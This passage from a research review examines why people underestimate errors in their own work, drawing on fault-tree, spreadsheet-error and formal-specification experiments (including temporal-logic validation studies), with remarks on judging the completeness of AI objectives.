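The first short tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, so students who saw it should have counted those failures under "all other problems". Judging by the estimates for the full tree, that branch should have received 46.8% of the failures, but they gave it only 14.0%. They assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

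In a second study, people who saw a short tree diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. Slovic and colleagues report that removing large parts of the diagram had little effect on how complete people thought it was.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, but their figures suggest that the mechanics did somewhat better. With the first short tree, the mechanics put 21.5% of failures under "all other problems", where 44.1% belonged. They had moved about 41% of the missing branches' share there, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only 29 mechanics. Even with their long experience, the mechanics overlooked more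 than half of what was missing.

Engineers also overlook possible failures in real systems. Slovic and colleagues cite a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. The designers had not kept the systems' control cables apart, so systems that were supposed to be independent could fail together.

Unlike authors checking their own work, participants in the fault-tree experiments judged a list that someone else had made. How much this difference matters depends on why people overlook the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that the missing causes do not come to mind. Ambiguity means that people are unsure where a cause belongs, and may for instance count a faulty starter as a battery problem.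 Credibility means that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

If credibility alone explained the results, they would have little bearing on authors, who have no outside expert to trust. Availability would affect authors at least as much as readers, because an author lists what comes to mind and may overlook the same omissions when she checks.

Searching for missing items may not do much to correct an author's overconfidence. MacGregor, Fischhoff and Blackshaw (1987) point out in *Search Success and Expectations with a Computer Interface* that people's expectations of success can affect how confident they are that a search was complete. An author who expects to find everything may stop when nothing more turns up and conclude that nothing is missing, when she may only have run out of ideas.

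Omissions cannot be the whole reason for overconfidence. Even without counting them, 44% of the spreadsheets in Brown and Gould's experiment had errors, so the users' average rating of "quite confident" was still somewhat too high.

Of these experiments, the fault-tree studies are the most relevant to whether people can judge the completeness of a formal AI objective, because the behaviours that a specification omits are much like the branches missing from the tree. But the students and mechanics had not written the tree, and nobody has similarly scored the confidence of people who write AI objectives.

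### Small chances in many cells

An author can have a realistic idea of how often she gets a single cell wrong and still underestimate the chance of an error somewhere in the spreadsheet. To estimate that chance well, she has to combine the small chances of error in many cells, which few people can do in their heads.

In his second experiment, Panko asked students how likely they were to make an error in a single cell. Their average answer was 12.5%. If errors in different cells are independent, the chance of at least one error among 42 cells, the number in his model solution for the income statement, is 1 − (1 − 0.125)^42, or 99.6%. For the wall problem, which has 25 cells, it is 96.5%. (Panko's paper misprints the formula with a plus sign inside the brackets, which would give a negative probability, but his results are correct.)

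The students' forecasts for whole spreadsheets were much lower:

| | 42-cell income statement | 25-cell wall problem |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the students' 12.5% per cell | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| Implied by 3.9% per cell, the average in 14 laboratory studies | 81% | 63% |
| Students' forecast before starting (no warning) | 40% | 34% |
| Actual share with an error (no warning) | 85% | 52% |

Panko reports that the laboratory average comes from 967 people working alone. Compared with that average, the students overestimated the error rate per cell about threefold but greatly underestimated the chance of an error somewhere in the spreadsheet. Their 40% forecast for the income statement would be right if they made an error in 1.2% of cells, about a tenth of the rate they had estimated.

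Panko concludes that the students' estimates were inconsistent and that poor intuitive statistics may underlie overconfidence. The estimates probably were inconsistent, but his averages do not prove it. Suppose 80% of the students had estimated a 0.6% chance of error per cell and the other 20% had estimated 60%. The average would be 12.5%, but the matching forecasts for 42 cells would average only 38%, close to the 40% that the students gave. It seems unlikely that a fifth of them expected to get most cells wrong. Still, the average forecast implied by their individual answers could be at most 99.6% and may have been much lower.

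The students may also have thought that errors come in clusters, because one misunderstanding can spoil several cells. Their two answers would agree if the 42 cells formed about four blocks, each either entirely right or entirely wrong. The actual error rates in the table were closer to what independence predicts, so the students would have been wrong about how errors occur in spreadsheets, even though their arithmetic was sound. Or the students may not have meant 12.5% literally. Someone who wants to say that a cell error is unlikely may write 10% without thinking about what that means for 42 cells.

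If people overlook how small chances of error accumulate, they should underestimate errors most in long spreadsheets. After finishing, the unwarned students put the chance of an error at about 30% for both spreadsheets, which underestimated it by 55 percentage points for the longer one and 21 for the shorter one. But length may not explain the difference, because the longer spreadsheet, the income statement, was also harder: it included the capital purchase.

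According to Panko, Reithel and colleagues (1996) showed people spreadsheets that were short or long and well or poorly formatted. People were substantially more confident in the accuracy of the long, well-formatted spreadsheet than in any of the others, even though a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error.

Failing to compound the error rate across cells explains only part of this result. People who ignored the number of cells would trust long and short spreadsheets equally, but Reithel's participants trusted a neat long spreadsheet more than a short one. Panko suggests that they saw a spreadsheet too large to test easily, took the formatting as a sign of quality and stopped thinking about it. He connects this to denial, in which people avoid facing something because dealing with it would be unpleasant. An author who dreads hours of testing might persuade herself that her spreadsheet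 does not need it. But the participants could also have reasonably assumed that somebody who formats a long spreadsheet carefully probably checks it carefully too.

### Hard tasks and noisy estimates

Some of the overconfidence in these experiments may come from the choice of task. Panko calls the *hard-easy effect* the most consistent finding in laboratory research on overconfidence. As a task gets harder, people's accuracy falls a lot but their confidence falls only slightly, so they look more overconfident.

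Fischhoff and Slovic produced a clear example while trying to show something else. They asked people to tell European from American handwriting, diagnose ulcers as malignant or benign, sort children's drawings by continent, predict whether share prices would rise or fall, and pick the winner from three racehorses. Before each test, some participants studied examples with the answers and others studied examples without them.

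| Task | Correct (answers shown) | Mean confidence (answers shown) | Correct (no answers) | Mean confidence (no answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 77.0% | 74.5% | 53.3% | 64.5% |
| Ulcers | 76.3% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Children's drawings | 54.1% | 66.7% | 52.3% | 67.7% |
| Share prices | 49.3% | 64.3% | 44.0% | 67.1% |
| Horse races | 41.5% | 60.3% | 39.1% | 65.1% |

Accuracy ranged from 39% to 77%, but mean confidence ranged only from 60% to 75%. People who had learned to recognise handwriting or diagnose ulcers were slightly underconfident, while those who tried to predict share prices or horse races were overconfident by 15 to 26 percentage points.

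Fischhoff and Slovic expected the answers to make people overconfident, and they tried to choose tasks that nobody could learn. For the handwriting test, they picked only samples that between 40% and 60% of a trial group had identified correctly. A researcher who selects difficult items this way will tend to find overconfidence, even if the same people would judge themselves accurately on ordinary items. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made this objection to much of the research that uses quiz questions.

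Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu also objected that random error in people's estimates can look like bias. Suppose the true chance of an error is 86%, and random error moves half the authors' estimates up by 40 points and half down by 40. The low estimates are 46%. The high ones would be 126%, but an estimate can't exceed 100%. The average is therefore 73%, and the group looks overconfident by 13 points although no author is biased towards optimism. If the true chance were 14%, the same random error would produce an average of 27%, and the group would look underconfident.

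Random error of this kind cannot explain most of Panko's first result. It pulls the average estimate towards the middle of the scale, but the 35 students who worked alone gave an average of 18%, far below the middle. Even if they had all known nothing and said 50%, the gap would have been 36 points instead of 68. The groups of three made errors in 27% of their spreadsheets, so random error should have pushed their average estimate above 27%, but it was 13%. This second comparison is much weaker because there were only 15 groups.

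Moore and Healy (2008) offer a statistical account that fits better, in which people who have little information about their own performance fall back on what they expected before they started. If a student assumes that about 15% of simple spreadsheets contain an error, and notices little while working that would change her mind, her estimate will end up near 18%. This explains why she stays close to her first assumption, but not why the assumption was so low. A lack of feedback could explain that, since an author who rarely hears about her errors has no reason to expect many.

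The objection about hard tasks is also weaker for spreadsheets. Panko meant the wall problem to be simple, but one wrong cell makes the whole spreadsheet wrong, so a long series of easy steps is hard to complete without error. Real spreadsheets are often longer, and the intensive audits he lists found errors in 94% of those they examined. High error rates are therefore typical of this work in a way that misleading quiz questions are not typical of general knowledge.

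The gap will not be 68 points on every task. Among Panko's unwarned students, the share of spreadsheets with an error ranged from 27% to 86%, while the students' average estimate of the chance of an error stayed between 13% and 31% and did not rise steadily with the error rate. If authors keep giving estimates in that range, they will be underconfident on a task so easy that only 5% of spreadsheets contain an error, though none of these experiments included such a task.

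### What authors expect of other people

People rank themselves above others in many areas. Slovic and colleagues cite studies in which the great majority believed they were better than average drivers. Moore and Healy predict the opposite for hard tasks. A person who struggles knows about her own difficulties but not other people's, so she may think others did better.

Panko asked students in both experiments about other people's errors as well as their own. The table shows their average answers after they had finished:

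| Condition | Own work | Other people's work | Actual share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, alone | 18% | 22% | 86% |
| First experiment, groups of three | 13% | 21% | 27% |
| Second experiment, income statement, no warning | 30% | 26% | 85% |
| Second experiment, income statement, warning | 52% | 45% | 68% |
| Second experiment, wall, no warning | 31% | 20% | 52% |
| Second experiment, wall, warning | 34% | 35% | 46% |

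In the first experiment, students on average thought that they had done better than others. For those who worked alone, this is weak evidence of overplacement. On average, they put others' chance of an error only four points above their own, and the median was 10% for both. Two students who each gave others a chance 70 points higher could have produced the whole difference.

In the second experiment, the unwarned students thought that others had done better. On average over the two tasks, they put the chance of an error at 31% for themselves and 23% for others. Panko calls this a surprise, but Moore and Healy would predict it for hard tasks. Their account also fits the groups of three, who had the lowest error rate and put their own chance of an error eight points below that of others. It does not fit the students who worked alone in the first experiment, whose task was as hard as any. Panko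 does not report whether any of these differences between students' estimates for themselves and for others is statistically significant.

The students misjudged how often everyone made errors far more than they misjudged how they compared with others. In the first experiment, those who worked alone underestimated their own error rate by 68 percentage points and other people's by 64, so favouring themselves accounts for at most four of the 68 points. Members of the groups of three, who had no reason to flatter people working alone, estimated those people's error rate at 33% when it was 86%.

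This makes it less likely that memories of corrected errors are the main cause of overconfidence. Students have no such memories of other people's work, although they may assume that others are much like them. A lack of feedback and a failure to compound small chances of error can explain both estimates more directly, because they would distort students' idea of how often any spreadsheet is wrong.

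Vanity may matter more once people learn the true error rate. In the class that Panko debriefed, most of the students who had worked alone still thought they had got the task right after learning how often others had failed, so ignorance of that rate no longer explained their confidence.

The evidence for overplacement in these experiments is weak and contradictory. The evidence for overestimation is much stronger. On all three tasks, unwarned students who worked alone expected far fewer errors than they made, and neither random error nor trick questions can explain most of the largest gap between expected and actual errors. The size of the gap will depend on how error-prone the task is, so the gap measured on these spreadsheets cannot be applied to other kinds of work.

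## Experiments that try to correct the misjudgment

If authors expect too few errors because they don't know how common errors are, telling them the error rate should make their estimates more realistic. Panko tried this in his second experiment. He also wanted to know whether students who expected more errors would make fewer.

### A warning about the error rate

Sixty business students took part, and 55 provided usable data. Each built two spreadsheets in random order, one for the wall bid and one for the income statement with the capital purchase. Panko warned 28 of the students, in bold type, that 80% of earlier students had made an error on the income statement and 40% on the wall. The other 27 received no warning. All 55 students estimated their chance of an error after reading each task and again after building the spreadsheet. The warned students seem to have taken in the figures,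 since all seven of them among the dozen participants Panko later questioned described the warning correctly.

Averaged over the two tasks, the warned students' estimates were 19 points higher than the others' before building (56% against 37%) and 12 points higher afterwards (43% against 31%). Over all students, Panko reports a fall from 49% to 38% during the work. (The group averages imply a starting figure of about 47%, and the difference may arise because this comparison left out four students.)

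The warning almost certainly raised the first estimates. Panko reports a p-value of 0.008, the probability of a difference at least this large if the warning had no effect. The p-value for the estimates made after building was 0.070, above the usual limit of 0.05, so he did not treat that effect as established. Both p-values appear to be one-sided, covering only differences in the direction he predicted. Two-sided values would be double, about 0.016 and 0.14.

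The averages suggest that the warning partly wore off, but they hide a large difference between the tasks:

| | Income statement, no warning | Income statement, warning | Wall, no warning | Wall, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate in the warning | none given | 80% | none given | 40% |
| Estimate before building | 40% | 60% | 34% | 53% |
| Estimate after building | 30% | 52% | 31% | 34% |
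| Actual share with an error | 85% | 68% | 52% | 46% |
| Calibration gap after building | 55 points | 16 points | 21 points | 12 points |

On the income statement task, the warning raised students' average estimate of their chance of error by 20 points before building and 22 points afterwards, so its effect did not wear off. On the wall task, it raised the estimate by 19 points at first but only 3 points by the end. Panko told the warned students that 40% of earlier students had made an error on the wall task, and they initially overreacted, putting their own chance at 53%. The bold type, or the 80% figure for the income statement, may have alarmed them.

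On the income statement, the calibration gap shrank by 39 points. Higher estimates of error account for 22 of these points and a lower error rate for the other 17. If the lower error rate was luck, the gap would still have shrunk from 55 points to 33.

Even so, the students only partly believed Panko's warning. They had read that 80% of earlier students had made an error on the income statement, but after building it they estimated that only 45% of other students had made one. They may have thought that their classmates were better than the earlier students, or that the task was easier than the warning suggested.

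A warning of this kind can bring authors' average estimate closer to the true error rate without helping them tell right spreadsheets from wrong ones, because every author gets the same figures. Panko does not report separate estimates for right and wrong spreadsheets. The unwarned students gave almost the same estimate for the income statement and wall tasks. The warned students correctly judged the income statement riskier, but they may only have been following the two figures they had read.

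The unwarned students may not have been a pure control group either, because Panko asked them about errors before they began. They later put their chance of an error at about 30%, while the students in his first experiment, who were asked only after finishing, put theirs at 18%. Being asked early may have made them warier, although the income statement was also harder this time. *Impact of Retrospective Confidence Prompts on Students’ Metacognitive Awareness and Skills* (Ogawa, Mostowfi and colleagues, 2025) studies confidence questions themselves as a possible aid, though its prompts come after a task.

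### Whether the warning improved the spreadsheets

Only 7% of the unwarned students got both spreadsheets right, compared with 25% of the warned students. Panko considers this perhaps his most important result, since it suggests that less confident authors do better work.

The percentages correspond to 2 of 27 students and 7 of 28. Panko reports a z-score of 1.78 for the difference. His text gives the significance level as 0.40, which would mean that chance could easily produce such a difference, but his table gives 0.040. The table is right for a one-sided test, though a two-sided test gives about 0.075.

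The z-test is also only approximate when so few students succeed. Fisher's exact test, which counts every way the nine successful students could have been split between the two groups, gives a p-value of about 0.08 one-sided and 0.14 two-sided. Panko had predicted the direction of the effect, which supports using the one-sided figure. However, he also acknowledged that earlier research had shown no direct link between confidence and accuracy, and a warning could have made students nervous and more error-prone.

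A small change in the counts would have changed the result a lot. If one more unwarned student and one fewer warned student had got both spreadsheets right, the figures would have been 11% and 21%. A rough 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about zero to 36 percentage points.

Counting only students who got both spreadsheets right also exaggerates the improvement. Panko's text describes the 7% as a share of all spreadsheets, but the error rates for each task show that the unwarned students built 17 correct spreadsheets out of 54 (31%) and the warned students built 24 out of 56 (43%). This improvement is much smaller than the tripling that Panko emphasises.

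The experiment is good evidence that a warning changes what authors expect before they start, and that the change lasts on the harder task. It is weak evidence that a warning reduces errors, and Panko later called the reduction "minimal". He also had no record of whether the warned students checked their work more, so even if the improvement is real, its cause is unknown.

### Feedback on a person's own judgments

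Feedback on an author's own judgments should be harder for her to dismiss than a warning about other people's errors, which she can treat as irrelevant to her. Panko reports that in a 1980 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, overconfidence fell over a long series of questions when people learned after each one whether they had been right. He also reports that in a 1987 study by Arkes and colleagues, people lost their overconfidence after feedback on five deceptively difficult problems.

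Both studies used problems that people could answer quickly. Panko proposed a similar experiment in which students would build a series of spreadsheets and receive detailed feedback on their errors at each step. Justin Goo tested feedback on spreadsheet development in a 2002 doctoral thesis at the University of Hawaii. According to Panko, the feedback reduced overconfidence somewhat but did not reduce errors by a statistically detectable amount.

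*Calibration of Confidence Judgments in Elementary Mathematics* (Rutherford, 2016) summarizes earlier research on students, which also found that training can improve calibration, the match between confidence and performance. That improvement often does not lead to higher achievement.

Feedback does not always reduce confidence either. Sieck and Arkes asked people to judge from five pieces of information whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult a statistical equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly, but they seldom did, and they performed worse than the equation. In the first two experiments, participants remained highly overconfident despite feedback on the outcomes or on their calibration. In the third, stronger calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence, and they then relied on the equation more and made better judgments.

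Lower confidence improved the results in that third experiment, but the participants only needed to use a better method that was already available to them. Panko's warned students had no such method. An author who suspects an error may still fail to find it, as happened to most of the students who debugged their own wall spreadsheets. Lowering an author's confidence is therefore more likely to improve her work if somebody else can inspect it.

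Vague warnings seem to have less effect than numbers. Fischhoff and Slovic repeated their experiment on children's drawings, this time warning participants that it might be impossible to tell European drawings from Asian ones. They said the drawings came from a leading proponent of the theory that children everywhere draw in similar ways, and they invited anyone who felt totally uncertain to answer 50% every time. Only six of the 76 participants did.

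Mean confidence was only about four to five percentage points lower than in the original experiment. Among participants who had studied examples without answers, accuracy was also lower, probably by chance, so they were overconfident by 17 points instead of 15. Panko's warning raised students' estimates of the chance of an error by about 20 points before they started. It may have worked better because it gave an error rate for the same task, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

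Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin (2009), in *How to undo biased self-assessments*, followed about 50 students in a preparatory semester in Prague that decided who could go on to graduate study in economics. The students predicted their scores and ranks in microeconomics exams, and whoever predicted most accurately on each question won 500 Czech crowns, about five hours' average wages. They were overconfident at first, but their predictions became more accurate as they learned about their own and others' performance, and the weakest students' predictions improved most.

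The weakest students also had the most room to improve, and the course had no comparison group without feedback. Fewer students took the final exam than the midterm, so the later predictions came from a slightly different group. However, Krajč and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment with the same students, using sums and questions about countries' populations. Information about past performance improved their self-assessments there too.

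Exam candidates get a mark every time, but spreadsheet authors would have to collect information about their accuracy themselves or get it from somebody who checks their work.

### Keeping a log of one's own errors

In the Personal Software Process, a method devised by the software engineer Watts Humphrey, programmers log each defect they find, when they introduced it and when they removed it. Over time, the log gives them an error rate based on their own work instead of other people's.

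Suppose a spreadsheet author has logged 40 errors in her last ten spreadsheets, 30 that she found before handing the spreadsheets over and ten that colleagues found afterwards. Her finished spreadsheets therefore contained an average of at least one error each. If errors occur independently at a rate of one per spreadsheet, the chance that a finished spreadsheet contains any is 1 − e^−1, or 63%. That figure would be a much better starting point for her next estimate than a general feeling that she is careful.

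A log of only the 30 errors she caught herself would mislead her, because only the ten her colleagues found show how often her finished work is wrong. A log therefore works best alongside inspection by others. Panko notes that software inspection teams report their results after every inspection, which he thinks gives programmers a reason to keep testing.

A fair test of defect logs would compare the error probabilities programmers state before and after keeping one for some time. Gruschke and Jørgensen, in *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, used a similar design to study a different judgment. Developers repeatedly assessed how uncertain their estimates of working time were and received feedback on how far those estimates were from the actual time. But the study had only five students and ten professionals, too few to show how developers in general learn from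 feedback. Feedback on errors is also less complete, because a developer always finds out how long a job took but may never find out how many errors it contained.

### Tests inside the spreadsheet

Testing tools could improve both the work and the author's judgment of it, because they reveal specific errors. Burnett, Fisher and Rothermel's *A Methodology to Improve Dependability in Spreadsheets* describes a family of techniques called "What You See Is What You Test". As the user tests a spreadsheet, visual signals in it show how thorough her testing has been.

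Tools of this kind have helped people correct errors. Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, a list of the group's studies up to 2004, includes an experiment with assertions, which are rules about what a cell's value should be. Everyone had the visual signals, but only some participants also had assertions, which computer scientists had written in advance. Those participants were significantly better at fixing bugs. In a smaller study, the six participants who could ask the computer to suggest test values did much better at changing a spreadsheet than the six who could not.

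In the smaller study, people tested with their own values as long as they could and asked for suggestions only when testing became difficult. In a later study of a tool that helps locate faults, participants again turned to the tool only after running out of their own ideas. An author who wrongly believes that her spreadsheet is correct may never reach that point. The summaries of these studies include no confidence figures, so they do not show whether the tools helped people judge their work more accurately.

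A display of how much the user has tested could also create false confidence, because the user has to decide whether each value is right. An author who forgot the fringe benefits in the wall problem expects a bid of $1,560, sees that value and approves it. The spreadsheet then looks better tested even though it still contains the error.

*Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) provides more direct evidence on confidence. It describes a method in which one user writes test scenarios for a spreadsheet, each with input values and the results they should produce. The computer reruns them whenever somebody changes a formula and reports any result that no longer matches.

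In two experiments, one with spreadsheet users and one with computer science students, participants had to extend a spreadsheet that compared mobile phone tariffs. One step was a trap in which inserting a column made some formulas look up the wrong values, turning a base price of €4.99 a month, for example, into €0.14. All participants had software that automatically searched for common faults, but only half also had test scenarios, written by participants in an earlier experiment.

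Most participants broke the spreadsheet, and the test scenarios made no significant difference to how many did. They did make a difference to confidence. The table combines the two experiments and leaves out participants who chose the middle of the seven-point confidence scale:

| | With test scenarios | Without test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and confident | 9 | 18 |
| Wrong and not confident | 13 | 5 |
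| Right and confident | 1 | 5 |
| Right and not confident | 0 | 0 |

Among participants whose spreadsheet was wrong, those who had test scenarios were less likely to be confident that it was right (9 of 22, or 41%) than those who did not (18 of 23, or 78%). The scenarios made people less confident but did not improve their work. The lower confidence was still useful, because someone who knows that a spreadsheet is wrong can ask for help before anyone relies on it.

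But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and nearly all the spreadsheets were wrong, so anything that made people doubt their work would look like an improvement in judgment. An experiment would also need many correct spreadsheets, and would have to check whether their authors stayed confident, to show that the scenarios improve resolution. Only one participant with test scenarios had a correct spreadsheet and a definite opinion about it.

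*Spreadsheet Guardian* also warns that automatic checks on their own could make people overconfident, because users may take a lack of warnings as proof that the spreadsheet is correct. This may explain why so many participants without test scenarios trusted spreadsheets with absurd prices. However, every group in the experiments had automatic checks, so the experiments cannot show that the checks made anyone more confident.

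### Giving examples instead of formulas

Another approach is to make the task easier, so that authors who expect few errors are more often right. Thorne, Ball and Lawson (2004), in *A novel approach to formulae production and overconfidence measurement*, asked 57 students to write five increasingly difficult formulas for turning marks into grades. On average, 80% of the answers were wrong. The students then repeated the five problems but only had to give example marks for each grade, and on average 98% of these answers were correct.

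The students were overconfident about their formulas, but their confidence in their examples roughly matched their accuracy. Thorne and colleagues compared a combined rating of confidence and difficulty with a score based on the number of errors, so their measure is not a calibration gap. The closer match does not show that giving examples made the students better judges, because anyone who is highly confident will be well calibrated when nearly every answer is right.

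All the students wrote the formulas first, so they already knew the problems when they came to the examples. More importantly, the two tasks were not equivalent, because a formula must give the right grade for every possible pair of marks, while an example covers only one.

In one of the problems, a student fails if either the exam or the coursework mark is below 40. Otherwise the grade depends on the average, with a merit starting at 55 and a distinction at 70. Suppose an author gives these four examples:

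| Exam | Coursework | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | Fail |
| 45 | 50 | Pass |
| 60 | 62 | Merit |
| 75 | 80 | Distinction |

All four are correct, but they also fit a simpler rule that uses only the average. Under that rule, a student with 35 in the exam and 85 in the coursework would get a merit instead of failing. The author would have to think of such a case and add it to exclude the simpler rule.

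Thorne and colleagues suggested that a machine might one day turn examples into formulas, but their experiment did not include one. It therefore shows that people can give correct examples, not that they can build correct spreadsheets from them. An author who works with examples also has to judge whether she has given enough of them, which the students never had to do. People who define an AI system's goal through examples of good behaviour face a similar problem, though none of the participants in these experiments did so.

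## Studies of people who read and write formal specifications

People are poor at judging whether a formal specification rules out every bad outcome, and they are almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people read specifications they had not written. Studies of people who write specifications are smaller, and only one of those described here asked authors how confident they were in their own specifications.

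### A specification that allows a losing plan

Here is a short formula in signal temporal logic, the language used in the two main experiments:

`F≤30 (x = 4 and y = 0)`

F stands for "finally", so the formula means "at some time in the first 30 steps, x is 4 and y is 0". Replacing F with G, which stands for "globally", would require the condition to be true throughout the 30 steps.

Suppose a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a grid, at column 0 and row 0, and has 30 steps to reach a goal at column 4 and row 0. A guard stands still between them, at column 2 and row 0. The robot loses if it comes within one square of the guard, counting diagonals, so it has to go around through row 2 or higher. An author writes:

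`F≤30 (y = 2) and F≤30 (x = 4 and y = 0)`

A robot that climbs to row 2, crosses to column 4 and comes down to the goal satisfies both clauses and wins in eight steps. But a robot that climbs to row 2, drops back to row 1, crosses directly above the guard and comes down to the goal also takes eight steps and satisfies both clauses, and it loses.

The author required the robot to visit row 2, but she meant that it should cross there. Replacing the first clause with `G≤30 (x = 0 or x = 4 or y ≥ 2)` would fix the specification, because the new clause keeps the robot out of the squares around the guard at all times.

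Someone checking the original specification can easily find a winning plan that satisfies it, but has to look for a losing plan that also satisfies it to see what is wrong.

### Accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues tested how well people notice such faults. They recruited 62 adults from a pool of volunteers at MIT and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems. The participants learned the game's rules and the notation, and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60.

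For each specification, participants saw a map of the game and judged the specification valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or invalid because a plan can satisfy it and still lose. Unlike Panko's students, they were paid for correct answers. They earned 67 cents for each one on top of a $5 fee, with a $25 bonus for the most correct answers.

On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 specifications correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. However, half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

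Unfamiliar symbols do not seem to be the main reason for the low scores. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The length of the specification made no significant difference either, although even the longest had only 49 symbols. People who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

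In the study by Siu and colleagues, participants gave more right answers than wrong ones on valid specifications (Cohen's *d* = 0.82), but more wrong answers than right ones on invalid specifications, which allowed a loss (*d* = −1.12). Cohen's *d* is a difference between averages divided by the standard deviation, and a magnitude of 0.8 or more counts as large.

Siu and colleagues attribute this pattern to *affirmation bias*, a tendency to call a specification valid whether or not it is. They suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In the grid example, this method gives the wrong answer.

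The scoring may exaggerate the bias. Participants who realised that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit, whereas the answer "valid" needed no reason.

But an experiment with only two possible answers also shows signs of the same bias. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), in which students and researchers judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants, who had all studied the logic, did better overall. In one round, however, right answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones when the sequence did not satisfy the formula. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every other comparison.

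A tendency to answer "valid" would lower a person's score less if most specifications were valid. If nine in ten were, someone who approved them all would be right 90% of the time but would miss every faulty one, and the purpose of validation is to catch those.

Many researchers who develop tools for formal specifications assume that people can interpret the specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 publications from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can interpret temporal logic. Only three cited any research on people to support the claim, and none had tested it on anyone but their own authors. The researchers therefore had little evidence for the claim, but this does not measure how confident they were.

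### Confidence in right and wrong judgments

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. Siu and colleagues compared each person's average rating for right answers with their average for wrong ones. Confidence was higher for right answers, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but it was tiny (*d* = 0.09). Averages on a scale from one to five cannot have a standard deviation much above two, so the difference was at most about 0.18 points. The ratings would have been almost no help in deciding which answers to recheck.

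The experiment therefore shows poor resolution. Siu and colleagues also describe their participants as overconfident. This is plausible because the participants were wrong more often than right, but the ratings cannot be used to measure the size of any calibration gap.

Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. They were very confident, and their confidence ratings did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Among the other 49, the difference was significant but small (*d* = 0.12).

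With only 13 people, a test would probably miss a difference as small as the one among the other participants, so the result doesn't show that expertise weakens the link between confidence and accuracy. It does suggest that a manager should not treat an expert's high confidence as proof that a specification is valid.

### Readers who had to give examples

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge a specification better if they first have to work out what it allows. They used a simpler game with no flag, in which the robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a guard.

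Fifty-five people each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group only gave answers. The other two groups first had to draw paths for the robot. They needed three winning paths that satisfied the specification to call it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, software rejected any path that did not satisfy the specification.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
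|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Paths required, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Paths required, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The differences between the groups were not significant, but the groups were small, so a useful benefit is still possible. The rough 95% confidence interval for the feedback group's accuracy runs from 6 points lower to 16 points higher than that of the group that drew no paths.

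The 65% may be somewhat too high, because Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up on the task. It also cannot be compared directly with the 45% in the first experiment, where participants had three answers to choose from.

Drawing three winning paths does not prove that a specification is valid. In the grid example, a participant could draw three different winning routes through row 2 that satisfy the specification, and then wrongly approve it.

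Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. When a specification was invalid, participants who got it wrong were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it than those who got it right. Some participants evidently gave the right answer for a bad reason, rejecting the specification because of a losing path that it did not allow. Without feedback, 34% of all paths broke the specification they were meant to satisfy.

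Unlike in the first experiment, participants were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications than valid ones. This fits the suspicion that the three-answer format had exaggerated affirmation bias in that experiment. One participant described imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is a good way to search for a losing plan. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such plans, or having software show them automatically.

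The confidence ratings again showed little resolution, and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any of the three groups. The group that drew paths without feedback came closest, with a p-value of 0.040, which is why Hurley and colleagues consider the method promising. But with three groups tested, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 12% of the time.

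People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and this correlation was stronger for wrong answers (0.53) than for right ones (0.32). Hurley and colleagues write that better performance justified this confidence, but in their main analysis such experience did not significantly predict accuracy.

All of these participants judged specifications they had not written. An author has an advantage over them because she knows what each clause is for, but that knowledge can also mislead her. She may read "visit row 2" as "cross in row 2" because that is what she meant. Neither experiment shows which effect is stronger.

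### Readers of the Z notation

Z is an older specification language based on set theory and logic, used mainly to describe software. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, describes four experiments with 120 people who knew Z. The participants had used Z for 4.6 years on average, and most were university staff.

The participants read short specifications and chose which of four conclusions followed. One specification, for a nuclear reactor, included the rule that if the cooler's temperature exceeds the maximum, the reactor's status is not OK. Participants learned that the status was not OK and had to say what this implied about the temperature. It implies nothing, because something else could have caused the problem. On some tasks with this structure, up to 45% of participants drew a conclusion that did not follow.

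Participants did far better on direct inferences. When they knew that a rule's condition was met and only had to apply the rule, 98% of their answers were correct. They could evidently read the notation, and their mistakes came from reasoning about what it implied. These were generally the same mistakes that psychologists have found in people reasoning in ordinary language.

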